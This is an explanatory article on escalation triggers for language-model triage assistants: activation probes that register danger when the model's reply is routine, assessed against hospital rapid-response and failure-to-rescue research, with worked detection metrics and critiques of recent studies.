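# Escalation triggers for AI models that register danger but do not act on it

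## What an escalation trigger is and why hospitals have studied the problem

An escalation trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that passes a case to a more capable responder when a signal crosses a threshold. Hospitals have used such rules since the 1990s. When a ward patient's pulse or breathing leaves a set range, a nurse calls a team with emergency skills. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can use the same kind of rule. A model's internal activity can distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones even when its written answer treats a dangerous case as routine. A trigger based on that activity would send the case to a clinician, a human reviewer or a stronger AI system.

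In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) instructed models to act as a triage assistant for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The assistant reads a patient's message and recommends an action such as calling 911, contacting a doctor or routine follow-up. In an invented example based on this setting, a woman 34 weeks pregnant writes that she has had a pounding headache since last night, sees flashing spots and has a swollen face and hands. These are warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that can lead to seizures and death. The model replies that headaches are common in late pregnancy and advises her to mention it at her next routine appointment. Meanwhile, a small classifier connected to the model's internal numbers gives the message a danger score of 0.95, but no one at the clinic sees the score or phones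 her.

Basu and colleagues measured this mismatch in triage models and call it the knowledge-action gap. It is the difference between the information a classifier can read from a model and how far that information is reflected in the model's output. One of their suggestions is to leave the model's answer unchanged and use the classifier as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review.

### Activations and probes

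*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. The model splits the text it is given into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms every list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

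A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the triage experiments, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. A 100-token message therefore produces about ten million activations before the first word of the reply.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as danger, from a model's activations. Basu and colleagues used a standard form, logistic regression:

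p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a list of activations from one layer. In the triage experiments, the activations were averaged over all the tokens of the message, giving 3,584 numbers. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, with a total of 0 becoming 0.5. For example, with only two activations, h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, and the score p is about 0.95.

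To train the probe, physicians first label a set of messages as hazardous or benign. The model processes each message, software stores the activations, and an algorithm adjusts w and b until hazardous messages tend to score high and benign ones low. The model does not change. The probe receives only the activations, not the text, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Probing also takes little extra computation because, as McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues point out in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a model produces the activations anyway when it answers users.

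The labels determine what a probe detects, and "danger" has meant different things in different projects. For the triage probes, it meant what physicians judged to be a clinical hazard. McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow. A calm question about a chemotherapy dose could count as high-stakes without being an emergency. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Before collecting labels, anyone building a trigger has to write down which of these it should catch.

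### What a high reading shows

A high score from a well-tested probe is evidence that the model's activations contain information that a simple formula can use to separate dangerous messages from harmless ones. It does not show that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the procedure. Developers train the model on its own task, and researchers later train the probe on the model's activations without reference to the model's output. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) likewise argues that models can encode a property incidentally, even when it is of no use for their task. In the pregnancy case, then, the probe could give a score of 0.95 even if the danger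 information had no effect on the model's choice of reply.

A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies danger. If most hazardous training messages mention symptoms and most benign ones concern appointments, a probe may do well by detecting any symptom, even a trivial one. A flexible probe can also mislead by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a method devised by Hewitt and Liang, which trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real one. A small difference suggests that the real probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity. Belinkov cautions that this check suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear, which matters here because danger usually depends on the whole message.

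Still less does a high score establish that the model believes the woman is in danger. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: rewording a sentence leaves the reading unchanged, and negating it reverses the reading.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects.
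- Use: the model draws on the state in producing its output.

They wrote these requirements for the truth of sentences, but the same tests make sense for danger. Good probe accuracy is relevant to the first requirement. When the answer recommends a routine appointment, it is unclear whether the last one is met.

An escalation trigger doesn't need most of this. Barez and colleagues list "early detection or triage before further analysis" among the appropriate uses of probing, and claims about what a model relies on among the inappropriate ones. A trigger needs a score that rises with danger, and it can work even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Whether the model uses that information matters far more when trying to correct the answer by altering the activations. Misleading cues are a more serious worry for a trigger, because a probe that has learned the typical wording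 of emergencies may miss one described in unfamiliar words.

### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. In an invented example, the clinic runs its probe on 100 messages, and physicians who read them all afterwards judge 10 dangerous and 90 harmless.

| Probe score | Dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | 6 | 4 | 10 |
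| 0.50 to 0.79 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Below 0.50 | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| All messages | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If the clinic flags every message that scores 0.50 or above, it flags 26.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 18 of 90, or 20%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous: 8 of 26, or about 31%.
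- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The table gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless message. A pair scores one point if the dangerous message ranks higher and half a point if both messages are in the same row. The total is 758 points out of 900, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

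Sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the positive predictive value all depend on where the clinic sets its threshold, but AUROC does not. At a threshold of 0.80, sensitivity falls to 60%, the false-positive rate falls to about 4%, and the positive predictive value rises to 60%. A high AUROC therefore does not determine how many emergencies a running system will catch, and subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC does not give a share of cases.

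Positive predictive value also depends on how common danger is. If only 10 in 1,000 messages were dangerous, and the probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the 0.50 threshold stayed the same, the clinic would flag 8 of the dangerous messages and 198 harmless ones. Fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) explains how to set the threshold in emergency triage. The worse a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral, the lower the probability at which a referral is worthwhile. If a miss is nine times as bad, the break-even point is a probability of 1 in 10. This arithmetic assumes that the score is a true probability, so that about 30 of every 100 messages scoring 0.30 are dangerous. Probe scores often need adjustment to meet this assumption.

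### Failure to rescue and the hospital response

In medicine, failure to rescue strictly means death after a complication that doctors might have treated. Silber and colleagues proposed it in 1992 as a measure of hospital quality. Tokareva and Romano explain in *Failure to Rescue* (2025) that the idea was that deaths after complications would reflect a hospital's quality better than the number of complications does, because rescue depends on the hospital's resources and preparedness. Their example is a woman who has trouble breathing and a fast pulse two days after a hysterectomy. Staff do not connect the signs with a blood clot in the lung, nobody orders the right tests, treatment comes late and she dies.

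Many writers now use the term more loosely. *Failure To Rescue*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies it to any failure or delay in recognising and responding to a hospital patient's unexpected deterioration. This looser sense is the one that applies to AI, since a model can fail to respond to a danger without anyone dying.

The organised response to deteriorating patients dates from the 1990s. *Rapid response systems* (Hillman, Chen and Jones, 2014) describes the wards of that time. The bedside nurse and the most junior doctor, often with little experience of serious illness, were the first to manage a patient who got worse. The senior specialist in charge might be elsewhere, or expert in one organ and unused to emergencies. Other departments normally took their time to give an opinion, while patients were getting older and had several illnesses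 at once. Investigators who reviewed the records found that many patients had had abnormal vital signs for hours before their hearts stopped. These signs were on the chart but had not led to adequate treatment, which makes them the closest hospital counterpart to a high probe score when a model's answer is reassuring.

A rapid response system is a hospital's arrangement for spotting deteriorating ward patients and sending a team to them. It differs from the older cardiac arrest team, which comes only once the heart or breathing has stopped. The system has two halves:

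- The detection side (clinicians say afferent limb) covers noticing and calling. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019) gives typical calling criteria: a heart rate over 140 or under 40 beats a minute, more than 28 or fewer than 8 breaths a minute, a sudden change in mental state, or serious concern on the part of any staff member. One criterion is enough. Other hospitals add several signs into an early-warning score.
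- The response side (efferent limb) covers coming and treating. The team may consist of intensive care doctors and nurses, or of a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist with a doctor on call. What matters, in the view of Hillman and colleagues, is less the profession of the responders than their skills and experience.

Most US hospitals now have some version of this, although trials of response teams have not settled how many lives they save.

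The parallel has limits. Doctors know why a racing pulse is a bad sign, but a probe's weights are learned from labelled examples and may have no such explanation. Staff can take many readings from a ward patient over several hours, while a single message may provide only one. The concern criterion is even harder to reproduce, because a worried nurse can call for help when every number is normal, and an automated service may have nobody in that position.

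### The chain from signal to outcome

Clinical writers divide escalation into similar steps. Ede, Petrinic and colleagues (2021) write in *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* that escalation succeeds when staff detect deterioration, communicate it and act on it. Tokareva and Romano call the steps recognise, relay and react. Dividing escalation more finely, into five steps, suits automated systems because it separates the measurement from the rule that interprets it, and the response from its result.

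| Link | On a hospital ward | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Vital signs or a nurse's concern | The probe's score for a message |
| Threshold | Heart rate over 140 | Score of 0.50 or above |
| Call | The nurse phones the team | Software sends the case to a reviewer |
| Response | The team examines and treats the patient | The reviewer reads the message and phones the woman |
| Outcome | The patient recovers | She reaches hospital in time |

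Some AI systems automate the steps between detecting danger and responding to it. In the design that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard instead of normal text generation, and Google has put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini. Blocking an answer may be enough for a request for attack code, but it would not help the pregnant woman, who needs someone to tell her to go to hospital.

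Losses accumulate along the chain. Suppose 8 of the clinic's 10 dangerous messages cross the threshold, 6 of those reach a reviewer, and the reviewer acts in time on 4. The detector's sensitivity is 80%, but only 40% of the patients in danger get timely help. A perfect probe would raise the number helped in time from 4 to 5 if the later links still lost the same proportions. Keeping the existing probe and eliminating the losses at the call and the response would raise it to 8.

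## Checking that the model registers danger and fails to act

A reported knowledge-action gap may be smaller than it looks, or absent. The probe may be responding to misleading cues instead of danger. The scoring may also be so crude that it counts sound advice as a miss, and reviewers would then receive cases the model had already handled well.

### The triage experiment

Basu and colleagues assembled 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazards and 68 were harmless. The hazards fell into 18 categories, including anaphylaxis, paediatric overdose and privacy problems. The other 200 cases were real messages from Medicaid encounters, stripped of identifying details, and only 12 of these were hazards. Three physicians labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

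Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered each message once in free text. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911", "emergency room", "call your doctor" or "same day". The model was counted as detecting a hazard if its answer contained any such phrase, and as treating the case as benign otherwise. On this scoring, it detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

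The team also trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers, using five-fold cross-validation so that each probe scored only cases it had not been trained on. AUROC ranged from 0.954 at the worst layer to 0.982 at layer 23. Choosing the best of 28 layers slightly overstates performance, but even the worst layer did well. Basu and colleagues then subtracted the sensitivity of 45.1% from the AUROC of 98.2% and reported the result as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

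### How large the gap is in comparable units

The 53 points are the difference between an AUROC and a sensitivity, so they do not correspond to any number of patients. The same subtraction can produce a gap between a detector and itself. The invented clinic's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 60% at a threshold of 0.80, which would give it a "gap" of 24 points without using any language model's answer.

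The paper's tables allow the probe and the model's answers to be compared in the same units. The probe at layer 23 was 96.25% accurate, with 15 errors in 400 cases. It still caught 129 of the 144 hazards if all 15 errors were missed hazards, and it flagged 15 of the 256 harmless cases if they were all false alarms. An AUROC can also be calculated for the model's answers. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the average of the sensitivity and the share of harmless cases left unflagged, here (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or about 0.65.

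| Measure | Probe at layer 23 | Model's answers, keyword scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 70% |
| Hazards caught, of 144 | at least 129 (90%) | 65 (45%) |
| Harmless cases flagged, of 256 | at most 15 (6%) | 40 (16%) |

On these figures, the probe still has a large advantage, catching at least 64 more hazards, or 44 percentage points of sensitivity. But much of this advantage depends on the keyword list. Because the prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, the model often wrote advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The list contained "contact your provider" but not this wording. When Basu and colleagues refined the list, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105, a sensitivity of 72.9%. This reduces the probe's advantage to at least 24 hazards, or about 17 points.

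For a trigger, the most useful number is how many hazards the probe would have flagged among those the answers missed. The paper does not report this number, but its totals set a minimum. With refined scoring, the answers missed 39 hazards, and the probe missed at most 15 in total, so it must have flagged at least 24 of those 39.

Even the refined figure may understate how often the model responded properly. About a quarter of the hazards concern prescription adherence (16 cases) or privacy (21 cases), and good advice on these need not include urgent wording. The prompt gave "routine follow-up" as an example of a recommended action. A model that noticed a patient skipping tablets and recommended routine follow-up had therefore followed the prompt, but the original keyword scoring counted this as a missed hazard. Keyword scoring can also overstate detection, because an answer that includes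 "go to the emergency room if it gets worse" counts as a detection no matter how reassuring the rest of it is.

Not all misses look like artefacts of this kind. Steerling-8B, the study's second model, detected none of four paediatric overdoses or three neurological emergencies on the original scoring, and the refined list raised its overall sensitivity only from 35% to 43%. Physicians would have to read the answers to determine how many hazards each model failed to address adequately. They would also need more than one answer per case. Basu and colleagues took a single reply at a setting that lets chance affect the choice of words, so some misses might disappear on a second attempt.

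### Whether the probe detects danger

The two sources differ sharply in how often they contain hazards: 66% of the physician-written cases and 6% of the real messages. This creates a shortcut. Consider a rule that ignores medicine altogether and flags every physician-written case. It catches 132 of the 144 hazards and leaves 188 of the 256 harmless cases alone, which gives an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256)/2 ≈ 0.83

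The probe is 80% accurate, compared with 70% for the model's answers. Physician-written vignettes probably read differently from real encounter messages, so a probe could learn to tell the sources apart by style.

The shortcut cannot explain the whole result, because the source rule makes 80 errors and the probe made 15. Even if all 15 were among the 200 physician-written cases, the probe classified 185 of those cases correctly, whereas labeling them all hazards would get only 132 right. So within that half of the data, the probe was using something other than source to separate hazards from harmless cases.

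The published totals are much less reassuring for the real messages. Only 12 of them were hazards, and a probe that missed all 12 could still have made just 15 errors overall. A clinic would run the trigger on real messages, and the overall AUROC of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well the probe performs on them.

The probe may also be separating messages mostly by the words they contain. At layer 0 it already reached an AUROC of 0.96 and made 18 errors, only three more than at layer 23. Little or no information has passed between words that early in the model, so averaging the activations over a message gives something close to a summary of its vocabulary. If most of the separation comes from vocabulary, it is a stretch to say the model knows about a danger, because a list of words could separate the messages too.

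Two further tests would settle most of this, and Basu and colleagues report neither.

- **A within-source test** trains and scores the probe on physician-written cases alone, then applies it unchanged to real messages. If AUROC stays near 0.98 on both, source was not the explanation. If it falls towards 0.5 on the real messages, the probe has learned little that a clinic could use. Twelve real hazards are too few for this, since each one moves the sensitivity by 8 points, so someone would have to collect more.
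- **A text-only baseline** trains an ordinary classifier on word counts, using the same five-way split. If it also reaches 0.98, the activations add nothing measurable to the words. A trigger could still work, but it would not need access to the model's internals. A much lower score for the word counts would show that the model's processing had contributed something.

Basu and colleagues also report that, among the 144 hazards, the activations indicate which ones the model will miss, with an AUROC of 0.81. This would be valuable for a trigger if it held up. They scored the cases using the difference between the average activations of detected and missed hazards, and they describe no held-out test. With 3,584 numbers per case and only 144 cases, this method will partly separate the two groups even when the labels are random, so the figure needs a test on new hazards.

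### Whether the answer fails to act

A public dispute over how to score answers arose around ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, a barrier to getting care and a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency. The prompt required a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. It did not allow clarifying questions. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter than D. This under-triage rate of 51.6% drew wide attention.

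Those 64 answers covered only two conditions. The service under-triaged worsening asthma in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the team added four classic emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 answers. The published reviews also include the objection that the 16 versions hardly affected the results, so the large number of answers overstated the amount of testing.

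Some of the explanations seem to show a knowledge-action gap. In one ketoacidosis case, the service wrote that the pattern was most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis, then chose C. The asthma explanations are harder to interpret as such a gap. In most of them, the service noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not visibly struggling to breathe, which suggests that the model had misjudged the urgency. Without access to the activations, we can't tell whether the service registered more danger than it wrote down.

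The same study tested an escalation rule already in service. ChatGPT Health can interrupt a conversation with a crisis message when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Across seven scenarios and 224 answers, the message appeared 41 times, and its appearance did not follow the level of risk:

- For a person who had identified a method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when the vignette added laboratory values and vital signs.
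- In two other scenarios with an identified method it never appeared.
- In one scenario without an identified method it appeared in 23 of 32 answers.

A rule like this can fail even when the model's own advice is sound, so anyone measuring a gap should score the advice and any automatic message separately.

Pulse Today reported OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that objection on other models. The first test used a new asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. With the same change, Gemini 3 Flash's correct answers rose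 from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both forms.

A second experiment by the same team, with the 60 original vignettes and six models, produced evidence against the idea that forcing models to answer with a letter causes the failure. The earlier result had looked like strong evidence for it.

| Message and form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
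|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 82% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84% | 21% |

Free text now produced the most under-triage, largely because of how two language models converted the prose answers to letters. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The four-letter scale has no such option, and the models assigned these answers to C. In addition, 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient was to check or report, which a chatbot can follow up on in a real conversation but not in a single-turn test. A physician audited 23 answers chosen to be difficult and considered 20 of them clinically safe.

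The team could not test ChatGPT Health, so the replication does not clear it. The replication does show that a measured failure can triple in size depending on the answer format, and that no format is neutral. Basu and colleagues had their model answer in free text because an earlier version of this work had warned about forcing the model to answer with a letter. Free text avoided that distortion, but the keyword list used to score the answers can also distort the result. Physicians should judge whether "see a doctor today" is an adequate response to severe asthma before anyone counts failures.

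### Where the danger signal weakens inside the model

Researchers can also change the form of the answer to look for the point at which danger information stops influencing the output. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 60 vignettes as patients might phrase them and gave them to three small open models. Each model read the same message with and without a multiple-choice instruction after it. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish the 28 vignettes for which the emergency department was an acceptable answer from the other 32. They trained each probe on 59 cases and tested it on the one left out.

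They took readings over the whole vignette and at the last token before the reply. The activations at that last token determine the first token the model writes. The ranges below cover both forms of answer.

| Model | AUROC over the vignette | AUROC at the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.49–0.53 |

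A probe on Qwen3-8B could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from the vignette, but did no better than guessing at the point where the model chose its answer. This drop in the probe's performance was statistically significant, as was the drop in the 12B model, while the smaller drop in the 4B model could be chance. These results are consistent with the model registering urgency as it reads and losing that information before it can shape the answer.

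There are several reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. The vignette reading used each internal feature's strongest response anywhere in the message, while the later reading used only one token. The probes also read activations that had been recoded by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, and for Qwen3-8B the recoding lost about a third of the original signal. In free text, a model can draw on the earlier message again as it writes each word, so urgency that the probe can't read before the first word may still affect later sentences. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also caution that, with only 60 cases, a high AUROC doesn't establish that the model uses the signal or that the probe would work on new patients.

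The behavioural results from the same models show another way to mistake a test artefact for a failure to act. Gemma 3 4B answered 55% of the vignettes correctly in multiple choice and 72% in free text. In 14 of the cases behind this difference, it had picked B when the correct answer was C. When the researchers repeated the multiple-choice test with the four options in every possible order, accuracy rose to 70%, close to the free-text result. The original layout of the answer key had evidently interacted with the model's preferences, a cause unrelated to any probe. Gemma 3 12B showed the opposite pattern, with 82% correct in multiple choice and 72% in free text, so researchers cannot apply the same correction to all models.

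### Similar gaps in cancer care and tool use

Without using a danger probe, other researchers have measured the gap between what models know and what they do. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine large models 2,005 decisions in cancer care, most drawn from US treatment guidelines. Software checked each model's written reasoning and its final decision separately. The reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision did not earn full marks in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model.

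This gap is much smaller than the one in the triage study, but it measures something different. It counts only knowledge that the model wrote down, so it would miss a danger that was visible only in activations. It can also overstate what the model knew. Models commonly listed two or three acceptable treatments, including the right one, and then asked for more information, but a model can name the right treatment among several without knowing that it is the answer. The gap was largest in the most cautious models and smallest in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini's small gap to its readiness to commit to an action, often a wrong one. A model with a small gap can therefore still make unsafe decisions, and a developer who tried only to minimise the gap might make a model rasher.

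A study of calculator and search engine use comes closer to the design that a danger trigger needs. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. When the tool was available, the models' choices about whether to use it conflicted with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. In the two models that the team traced case by case, most conflicts occurred when a probe correctly indicated whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite. Many of these cases had probe scores close to 0 or 1, so the conflicts were not limited to borderline readings.

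The team then compared the probe with the model on questions held out from training. They forced a tool call when the probe classified one as necessary and blocked it otherwise. The resulting error rate is the probe's own, measured on the same questions and in the same units as the model's. On arithmetic, errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell from about 30% to 20% for Qwen and from 29% to 16% for Llama.

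A useful comparison is the trivial rule of never using the calculator. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only about 14% of the arithmetic problems, and nearly all its errors were unnecessary calls. The rule would have cut its error rate to about 14%, so most of the apparent improvement did not require a probe. Llama-3.1-8B needed the calculator on 41% of the problems and failed to call it on 30%. For that model, the rule would have left an error rate of 41%, against the probe's 15%. The Llama result is therefore better evidence of a failure to act, and closer to the case of a model that leaves a dangerous message unanswered. It still lacks a text-only baseline, however. Cheng and colleagues note that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is partly visible in its text, so a classifier given only the length of the sum and the size of its numbers might also do well.

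Asking the model whether it needs help is simpler but unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues had models answer yes or no before starting, the answers matched actual need poorly, and the question itself changed tool use on up to 49% of the problems. Stated confidence is no better as a warning sign. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency carried a high confidence rating, as did 95.6% of all rated answers.

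### Checklist for accepting a claimed gap

1. **Define danger and adequate action before scoring.** Physicians, or experts in whatever field the trigger serves, should decide which responses are acceptable for each type of case. The prompt must ask for the same thing that the scoring rewards.
2. **Read the answers.** If software or another model does the scoring, experts should check a random sample of its verdicts, with extra attention to the supposed misses.
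3. **Repeat the test.** Ask each question several times and in at least two forms, including the one that real users will meet. For multiple-choice questions, change the order of the options. Keep a separate count of the cases in which the model fails every time.
4. **Hold back cases.** Choose the layer, settings and threshold on one set of cases and report results on another.
5. **Try to match the probe without the model.** Train one classifier on word counts and another on incidental facts such as source and length. If either does as well as the probe, the evidence for a gap inside the model is weak, even if the detector is useful.
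6. **Report each source separately.** A good overall figure is not enough if the probe fails on the kind of message that the trigger will screen, or if too few dangerous messages of that kind were available to tell.
7. **Compare decisions with decisions.** Fix the probe's threshold, then give sensitivity and false-positive rate for the probe and for the model's answers on the same cases.
8. **Count the overlap.** State how many dangerous cases the probe flagged and the answer mishandled, with a margin of error, and how many harmless cases the probe would send to reviewers along with them.

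## Finding where the chain from danger to help breaks

A count of bad outcomes does not show where a safety system failed. A hospital may have many deaths after surgery because more of its patients develop complications, or because it saves fewer of those who do. Failure-to-rescue research separated these two explanations, and later studies looked for the step at which help failed to arrive.

### Complications and the deaths that follow them

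The 1992 study that introduced the measure covered 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. They had a planned gallbladder removal or an operation to remove prostate tissue. The study used three rates:

- Death rate = patients who died ÷ all patients
- Complication rate = patients with a complication ÷ all patients
- Failure rate = patients who died after a complication ÷ patients with a complication

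Complication rates varied mainly with patient characteristics, while failure rates varied more with hospital characteristics and less with how ill patients were on admission.

Two later analyses ranked US hospitals by death rate, adjusted for patients' risk, and compared the best fifth with the worst. One covered 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. The other covered Medicare patients who had one of six major operations, such as a heart valve replacement or removal of the pancreas.

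| | Lowest-mortality hospitals | Highest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **General and vascular surgery** | | |
| Deaths, all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Major complications | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths after a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| **Six major operations** | | |
| Deaths, all patients | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications | 32.7% | 36.4% |
| Deaths after a complication | 6.8% | 16.7% |

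In both analyses, the worst hospitals had only slightly more complications than the best, but far more of their patients with complications died. For every 1,000 general and vascular patients, the worst hospitals had about 182 with major complications, of whom 39 died. Matching the best hospitals' complication rate alone would have reduced those deaths to about 35, while matching only their death rate among patients with complications would have reduced them to about 23.

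The failure rate doesn't show whether staff overlooked the complication, called for help too late or gave the wrong treatment. It also depends on record-keeping, since a hospital that records only its worst complications will appear to rescue few patients.

The same separation is useful for an AI triage service. The clinic has little control over how many pregnant women write to it with warning signs, and a busy month will bring more bad outcomes even if the service has not got worse. The share of dangerous messages that end without adequate help in time is a better measure than the number of bad outcomes. To calculate it, someone has to look for dangerous messages among those that raised no alarm.

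### Staff who recognised the danger and did not call

Four hospitals in Melbourne provide the closest human parallel to a model that registers danger but gives a routine answer. In 2007 their safety unit identified 11 cases in which patients came to significant harm after staff had not called the emergency team. The calling rules were well established, and reviews of the cases found no obvious cause in training, motivation or understanding. Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, investigated in three ways:

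- **A one-day survey.** On a morning in April 2009, they read the charts of all 570 adult inpatients outside critical care areas. In the previous 24 hours, 23 patients had met the calling criteria, and staff had made no call for 10 of them. The researchers called the team themselves for one patient, who went to intensive care and had emergency surgery that day.
- **An audit of emergencies.** Over roughly two months, they examined cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and deaths. They looked for patients who had met the criteria for at least four hours beforehand without a call, and found 31 more missed calls.
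- **Interviews.** They spoke to 91 nurses and doctors involved in missed calls.

Of the 91 staff, 63 (69%) had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 69 (76%) had been quite or very concerned. At least 41 must therefore have been in both groups. The team often interviewed several staff about the same patient, so these percentages do not measure the share of missed calls in which somebody had recognised the danger.

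Eighty-three of the staff gave usable answers about their reasons for not calling, and they could give more than one. The most common reason, given by 45 people (54%), was that the situation seemed under control on the ward. Twenty-five said that the intensive care team was already involved but had no free bed, and 14 thought the treating team had enough experience with that kind of patient. Only one felt too junior to call. About half had been waiting for a doctor's review, and a similar number for tests or treatment. Most of these people had therefore responded to the danger in some way, but had not made the call that the rules required.

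The team held the interviews within 72 hours of the emergency, so staff already knew that the patient had collapsed. Some may have remembered being more worried than they were, or looked for a respectable reason for not calling. But their confidence had some basis. Only one of the 23 unstable patients in the one-day survey had a serious adverse event, so a nurse who skipped the call would usually have seen the patient come to no harm. Shearer and colleagues suspect that staff saw the criteria as a poor guide to who needed the team, and they doubt that making the rules mandatory would help.

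### How often calls are missed or late

The Melbourne numbers are small, but larger studies also found many missed and late calls. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of the detection side. Nine of them reported delayed or missed calls in 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. Definitions of a late call ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours after the first abnormal reading.

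The lowest of those figures comes from a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. In *Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes*, Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues (2013) followed 1,148 patients whom the emergency team had seen, 246 of them after a late call. Within 30 days, 61.8% of the patients with late calls had died, compared with 41.9% of the others. Late calls were still associated with higher mortality after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

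A smaller Portuguese study found a similar rate of delay but no clear difference in deaths. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, classed 63 of 285 calls (22.1%) as late. Hospital mortality was 54.0% after late calls and 50.5% after the rest. With so few late calls, the data are compatible with mortality being anywhere from about 10 points lower to 17 points higher after a late call. The paper's conclusion nevertheless refers to higher mortality after late calls, which these data do not establish.

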